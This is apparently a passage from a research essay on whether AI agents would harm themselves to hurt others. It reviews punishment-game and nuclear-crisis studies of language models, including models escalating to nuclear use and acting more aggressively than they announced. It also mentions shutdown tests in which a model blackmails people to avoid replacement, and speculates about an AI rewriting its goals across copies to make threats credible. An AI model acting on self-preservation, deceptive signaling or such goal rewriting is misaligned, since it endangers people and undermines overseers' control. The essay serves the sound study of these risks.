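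Something similar has already happened to written job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became widely used, tailoring an application better to the job by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once language models could do the tailoring, employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulation without this signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

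*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that after a large online labour platform introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between how well workers tailored their cover letters and whether they got callbacks fell by 52 per cent. Employers relied more on workers' past jobs instead. B might likewise pay less attention to A's crashes and more to A's record of carrying out threats.

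A record from low-stakes cases may mislead B. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which language models announced each move before choosing it. At low levels of escalation, Claude mostly did what it had announced. Once the crisis turned nuclear, 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than its announcements, and its opponents failed to adapt.

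B must also know that the damage is real. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) lists three qualities that make a signal look costly to others: it is hard to fake, they can verify it, and it involves self-sacrifice. A ruined machine may look like a sacrifice. B can check that the machine has stopped, but it's much harder to check that nobody has a copy of A stored elsewhere.

### When the observer doesn't know what the agent values

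Even if no copy of A exists, B can't measure A's sacrifice without knowing A's goals. Most people fear pain and death, so a person who accepts them shows how much they are willing to sacrifice. For a machine, a loss of 4 units could count as 3 or 7 under its own goals, or even as a gain. One of Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking agents would wreck itself because shutdown is its goal, and B would be wrong to interpret this as courage in a dispute over orders.

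The loss may also fall on someone else, since A's machines belong to its company. If A cares little about the company's property, destroying the machines is almost no loss to A. B would then learn how much of that property A is willing to waste, but not how much loss A itself would endure.

A's values might also change after B has worked them out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem for states, as part of asking how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A sacrifice that proves one government's good intentions may prove little about the next government's, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The problem could be worse for an AI system, because its developer can retrain it overnight.

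Patell and Guest also describe a power shift problem, in which a loss that seems large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer. Similarly, if A gives up 4 of its 20 units, B may learn how A behaves when it is weak, but B learns less about what A will do once A has 2,000 units and B can no longer hurt it.

### What could still be costly

A copy of A can't bring back money that A has given away for good, computing time that has passed or a delivery date that A has missed. But a permanent loss doesn't necessarily show which kind of A took it. If A gives away 4 units of money, both kinds of A lose 4, and either would do so for a reputation worth 5.

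Missing a delivery date could better separate a resolute A from an irresolute one. A resolute A can use its idle machines to catch up and loses only 3 units in penalties, while an irresolute A falls further behind, loses the customer and is 7 units worse off. Restoring A from a copy does not undo either loss, because the customer has still gone without the work.

Tied hands also remain useful if restoring a copy of A cannot undo the penalty, as with a deposit in a smart contract. B and other rivals could create such a penalty themselves by treating every copy of A as responsible for a threat that A failed to carry out. A restored A would then inherit the bad reputation.

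The greatest sacrifice A could make may be its goals, because retraining can set an old goal back further than deletion would. An irresolute A could make itself vengeful by rewriting its goals in every copy. This change would make A resolute as well as send a signal. B doesn't have to work out what A sacrificed, but it does have to make sure that the change is real and will last, which means knowing that nobody has kept the old weights and that A's company won't train the desire for revenge out again.

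## What language models do when harming another costs them

So far, A's behavior has followed from its assumed preferences. With language models, researchers can set up situations in which a model has to give something up to hurt another player, and count how often it does so.

### What a proper test would need

To show that a model knowingly harms itself in order to harm someone else, researchers would have to impose a real loss on the model, such as a cut in the computing power it needs for its work. The model would have to understand the loss and be free to avoid it by leaving the other party alone. The researchers would also have to rule out that the model was following orders, expected a later benefit or had misread the situation.

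Suppose an experimenter gives A a task, some capacity to do it with, and a switch that costs A 4 units and B 8. If A uses the switch, the experimenter restarts A from the same saved state and changes one thing at a time:

- The switch costs A 7 units instead of 4. An A with an α of 0.6 values B's loss at 4.8, so it should stop using the switch if it understands the price.
- The switch costs A 4 units and does nothing to B. If A still uses it, A is confused or wants something other than B's loss.
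- B will lose 8 units whatever A does. An A that wanted B's loss no longer has any reason to pay.
- B is about to close down for good, and nobody will learn what A did. Only a spiteful A should carry on.

None of the experiments below imposes a real loss on a model, but some of them meet several of the other requirements.

### Paying to punish

In punishment games, a player gives up some of their own winnings to reduce someone else's. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in one such game. A player called the dictator divides 30 points between himself and a receiver. An observer, who has 10 points, can then wipe out everything the dictator kept by giving up a number of points that varies from 0 to 9. Economists call this third-party punishment because the observer is the third party. But in the power-line example, the observer corresponds to A, and the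 dictator corresponds to the third party who gets hurt.

Each encounter is anonymous and happens only once, so the observer can't profit by teaching the dictator a lesson or by gaining a reputation. The highest rates are also close to A's. Giving up 9 points to destroy 20 works out to 0.45 points for each point destroyed, and giving up 9 to destroy 16 works out to about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for A.

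Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 play as 4,068 different agents, and compared them with 1,017 people. The models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 44.9 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person had an even chance of punishing, o3-mini's chance would be about 92 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's about 98 per cent. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the dictator kept 16 points instead of 15, and stayed high above that.

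That jump counts against a general wish to see others lose, because a dictator who splits the points equally still has 15 to lose. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain it either. If the dictator has 16 points and the receiver 14, wiping out the dictator's points widens the gap from 2 to 14. The models seem to have punished unfairness itself, but the game can't show whether they wanted unfair people to lose, as a vengeful agent would, or followed a rule that unfairness deserves punishment.

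The results give some evidence about whether the models understood the price of punishing. GPT-3.5 punished more often as punishment became more expensive, which is hard to explain if it treated the price as a loss. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were more sensitive to the price than the other two models but less sensitive than people.

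Players also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after seeing the split, and how strongly. When Liu and colleagues left this question out, both people and models punished less. The question affected every model except o3-mini more than it affected people. It didn't change anyone's points, so a model's apparent willingness to give up points to make someone else lose some can depend on the other questions in the prompt.

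### Whether reasoning makes models more selfish

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers. Each model played three punishment games 100 times each. In the first, it could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with it, and in the second, one who had failed to cooperate with someone else. The third was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The table gives results for three of the four pairs of models.

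| Non-reasoning model → reasoning model | Punished for failing to cooperate with the model | Punished for failing to cooperate with someone else | Share accepted in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% | 10.0% → 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% | 9.2% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% | 10.0% → 21.9% |

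The OpenAI and Google models punished less when they reasoned, though the difference between GPT-4o and o1 in the ultimatum game could be due to chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model was less likely to punish on its own behalf but more likely to punish on someone else's, and it required a larger share to accept an offer in the ultimatum game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed in the same directions as DeepSeek when it used extended thinking.

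The ultimatum game allows a rough estimate of α. Let s be the smallest share a model accepts. If the model refuses that share, it loses s and the proposer loses 1 − s, so a model that is indifferent between accepting and refusing has an α of s/(1 − s). The averages in the table give an α of about 0.07 for o1, 0.11 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, all well below the 0.5 that A needs before it will cause the fault.

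But a single α doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1's behaviour. With an α of 0.28, it would have paid at most 4 or 5 points to wipe out a dictator's 16 to 20 points, yet it punished far more readily than people did when punishing could cost up to 9. It also never cooperated in 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma or 100 rounds of a public goods game, although it paid to punish others every time they failed to cooperate. Spite doesn't explain these choices, because DeepSeek-R1 gave away an average of 27.6 per cent of its money when it was the dictator, whereas a player who wanted others to lose would have kept all of it.

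GPT-4o's results are just as hard to explain by spite. It punished in 98 per cent of cases when someone else was the victim, but only 13 per cent when it was the victim. Revenge would produce the opposite pattern, unless the price of punishing differed enough between the two games to reverse it.

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning pushes models towards individual rationality, so they both help and punish less. In the simple model's terms, reasoning moves α towards 0, whether it starts positive or negative. This fits the OpenAI and Google models well, but DeepSeek and Claude only partly.

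### Refusing money when sad

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that reasoning moves models towards maximising their expected gains. They first tested whether models' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. For example, a model that prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. Non-reasoning models often failed these tests, and Tak and colleagues regard the use of non-reasoning models in economic games as ungrounded. If they are right, many of the payments in the left half of each column in the table may not reflect any stable weight on another player's loss.

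Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They induced emotions either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with the feeling to the model's activations. When made "sad" or "disgusted", Qwen3 refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, as people in those moods do. A responder who refuses an offer of 3 units out of 10 loses 3, and the proposer loses 7, so the induced emotion made the model more willing to lose something so that somebody else would lose more.

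However, sadness also made Qwen3 give away more money when it was the dictator, whereas a higher α would have made it give less. The emotion seems to have activated various behaviours that people associate with sadness, some generous and some destructive.

When a prompt described even mild fear, the model refused every gamble, however good the odds. Adding fear to its activations had weaker and less reliable effects, more like those seen in people. If A were as suggestible, someone who could write to it might change what it was willing to lose in a dispute with B without changing the stakes.

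### Punishing people who contribute

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models play the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues used in their study of antisocial punishment. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so each one costs the player 0.6 tokens and gives the other three a total of 1.2. In one version, players can then pay to sanction each other.

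Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models punished players who contributed, as some people did in Herrmann's experiments. A model that does this pays to hurt a player whose contributions increase its own earnings, which on its face is a better sign of spite than punishing an unfair dictator. As with people, though, revenge could also explain it. Teo found that punishment had no effect on the models' cooperation, whereas it usually makes people cooperate more.

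Other results make it doubtful that the models had worked out what they were doing. In the version without sanctions, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round as they learned how the others behaved, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Even the largest model almost never held back its tokens in the last round, when nobody could respond. Teo argues that the models recognise what kind of game they are in, retrieve a typical way of playing it, and stick to that without revising their view of the other players. If so, a sanction against a contributor need not be revenge for anything the contributor did.

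Size did affect how well the models followed the game. When told that the others had contributed one token more on average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its contribution by 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, depending on the randomness setting. The 32-billion-parameter model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Smaller models also contributed more when the prompt described the game as competitive than when it described it as cooperative. A payment by a smaller model is therefore weak evidence that it knowingly accepted a loss. The study is also a working draft and covers only one family of models.

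### Nuclear war as self-damage

*AI Arms and Influence* simulates nuclear crises in which both sides suffer when either escalates. Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the other side's capital and cities. The more aggressive side gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

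Fighting also wore down both sides' forces. Each side lost about 23 per cent of its conventional forces in a turn when both used tactical nuclear weapons, and 70 per cent when both launched all-out attacks. Every turn's briefing to the models included how effective their own forces still were.

The models accepted these losses readily. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. By Payne's count, opponents de-escalated after 4 of 28 nuclear uses, or 14 per cent, though elsewhere he gives the figure as 18 per cent. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

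Escalation won territory, so this is not yet self-damage for the sake of harm. The models were like an A that causes the fault to win orders from B. A closer case would be a model that chose an exchange it expected to ruin its own side.

None of the reasoning that Payne quotes shows a model doing this. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Two were GPT-5.2's, but the simulation caused both. To represent accidents, it occasionally replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and had described those strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". The main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 didn't choose the all-out attacks, although some footnotes list them as its choices.

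Gemini launched the third attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario called First Strike Fear. According to the briefing, the enemy might attack within hours, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini reasoned that its opponent was hiding its final preparations and that time for pre-emption was running out. Based on the information it had, attacking was the way to save its own side.

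Gemini came closest to accepting ruin for both sides in a different game, a contest over mineral deposits. It threatened to attack its opponent's population centres unless all operations stopped, and declared that "we either win together or perish together". Schelling's man on the porch makes the same kind of threat. Gemini didn't carry it out, and its only deliberate all-out attack was in First Strike Fear.

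GPT-5.2 weighed the danger to itself more explicitly. In another contest over the minerals, it was behind Claude on the last turn, and whoever held more territory at the end would get everything. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons could invite retaliation, "but the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it used one and won. It accepted a risk of damage to avoid a certain loss, but did not knowingly choose damage. The rules also limited the risk, because the game ended before Claude could respond.

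A side about to lose everything has little left to lose by damaging itself, so the break-even rule predicts that deadlines will make models more reckless. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadline scenarios also described different crises, so he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

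### When models only give advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states instead of leading fictional ones. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. ERNIE 4.5 chose nuclear threats or use least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM-4.7 most often, in 23 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

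GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games but, like the other models, hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. The two rates aren't directly comparable because each game involves many choices. Still, Payne's games rewarded escalation with territory while the other study offered no rewards, which suggests that the prospect of winning accounts for much of the violence in the games.

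The models' advice also varied between runs, with the country they advised and with the wording of the prompt. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

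Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare these with, and the adviser loses nothing no matter what it recommends. Their results are relevant to self-damage mainly because they show how little one answer reveals about a model. If A caused the fault in 2 per cent of its disputes, someone who watched a single dispute would almost certainly conclude that A never causes it. Over 100 independent disputes, A would have about an 87 per cent chance of causing the fault at least once.

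### Harming others to survive

Some safety tests tell a model that people are about to shut it down or replace it, and give it a chance to prevent this by hurting someone, for instance through blackmail. These tests measure whether a model will harm someone to protect itself, whereas an A that causes the fault gives up something of its own to do harm.

Suppose A can save 4 units of its own capacity by making B lose 8. A's utility from doing so is 4 + 8α, where α is the value A places on each unit B loses. This is positive for any α above −0.5, so A would do it whether it was selfish or spiteful, and would refuse only if it was fairly altruistic. The test can therefore show that a model doesn't care enough about others, but not that it would accept a loss to hurt them.

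It also doesn't show whether the model would ever sacrifice itself, because it doesn't show whether the model values survival for its own sake or only as a means to another goal, as Omohundro's chess robot does.

An experimenter could reverse the shutdown test by telling a model that it will keep running if it does nothing and will be shut down if it harms the other party. Varying what the model would lose would show what it counts as a loss. Hao and Ho's results suggest that this depends on what the model has learned to identify with. If a model trained to identify with its weights were as willing to harm the other party when it would lose every copy as when it would lose one process, it would probably not be weighing its own loss at all.

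A prompt could also state that taking 8 points from B will cause the model pain of a given intensity, which the experimenter then raises step by step. If the model stopped taking the points at some level, that would show that it could trade off a described pain against B's loss, but not that it could feel pain or would respond the same way to a real cut in its capacity.

### Points, roles and familiar games

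A model that gives up 9 of its 10 points works exactly as well as it did before, whereas a person who gives up money has less to spend. The model's choice may therefore show only how it thinks a player should behave. An experimenter could make the points matter by letting the model exchange them for computing time on a later task it has to complete. Models might then be more careful with their points, but no result described here shows whether they would.

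Role-play creates a similar gap between a model's behavior and its preferences. In Payne's simulation, Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. The briefing had already described one of the two leaders, Premier Beta, as an unpredictable man who keeps his adversaries guessing, and Claude wrote in much the same way when it played him. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would choose such a conflict without being assigned a role in one.

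The distinction may matter less for B. If A's company tells it to act as a ruthless trader and gives it control of a real breaker, B loses the same 8 units when A causes a fault in character. Role-play is poor evidence of a model's intrinsic goals, but better evidence of what it might do when given a similar role and real tools.

The models' training data also includes textbook accounts of ultimatum, public goods and nuclear brinkmanship games and of how people behave in them, so a model that refuses an unfair offer may be repeating a well-known finding. Liu and colleagues asked models to express emotions as numbers, partly to make memorised phrases less useful, and Li and Shirado didn't tell models in advance how many rounds a repeated game would have, but neither measure disguises the game. A story about two systems on a power line, with losses of 4 and 8, would be less familiar, especially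 if the experimenter varied the numbers so that no standard answer fitted every version.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those in any of these studies. The punishment games mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5's odd response to prices is not a good guide to how a current system would behave. Teo notes that more capable models hold back contributions in the last round of a public goods game, which the models he tested almost never did. If reasoning continues to push models towards their own expected gain, newer ones may be less willing to pay to harm another player when nothing in the prompt encourages it. But Tak and colleagues found that reasoning also makes models more responsive to induced emotions, so a current model might refuse to pay under a neutral prompt and agree under one that induces anger.
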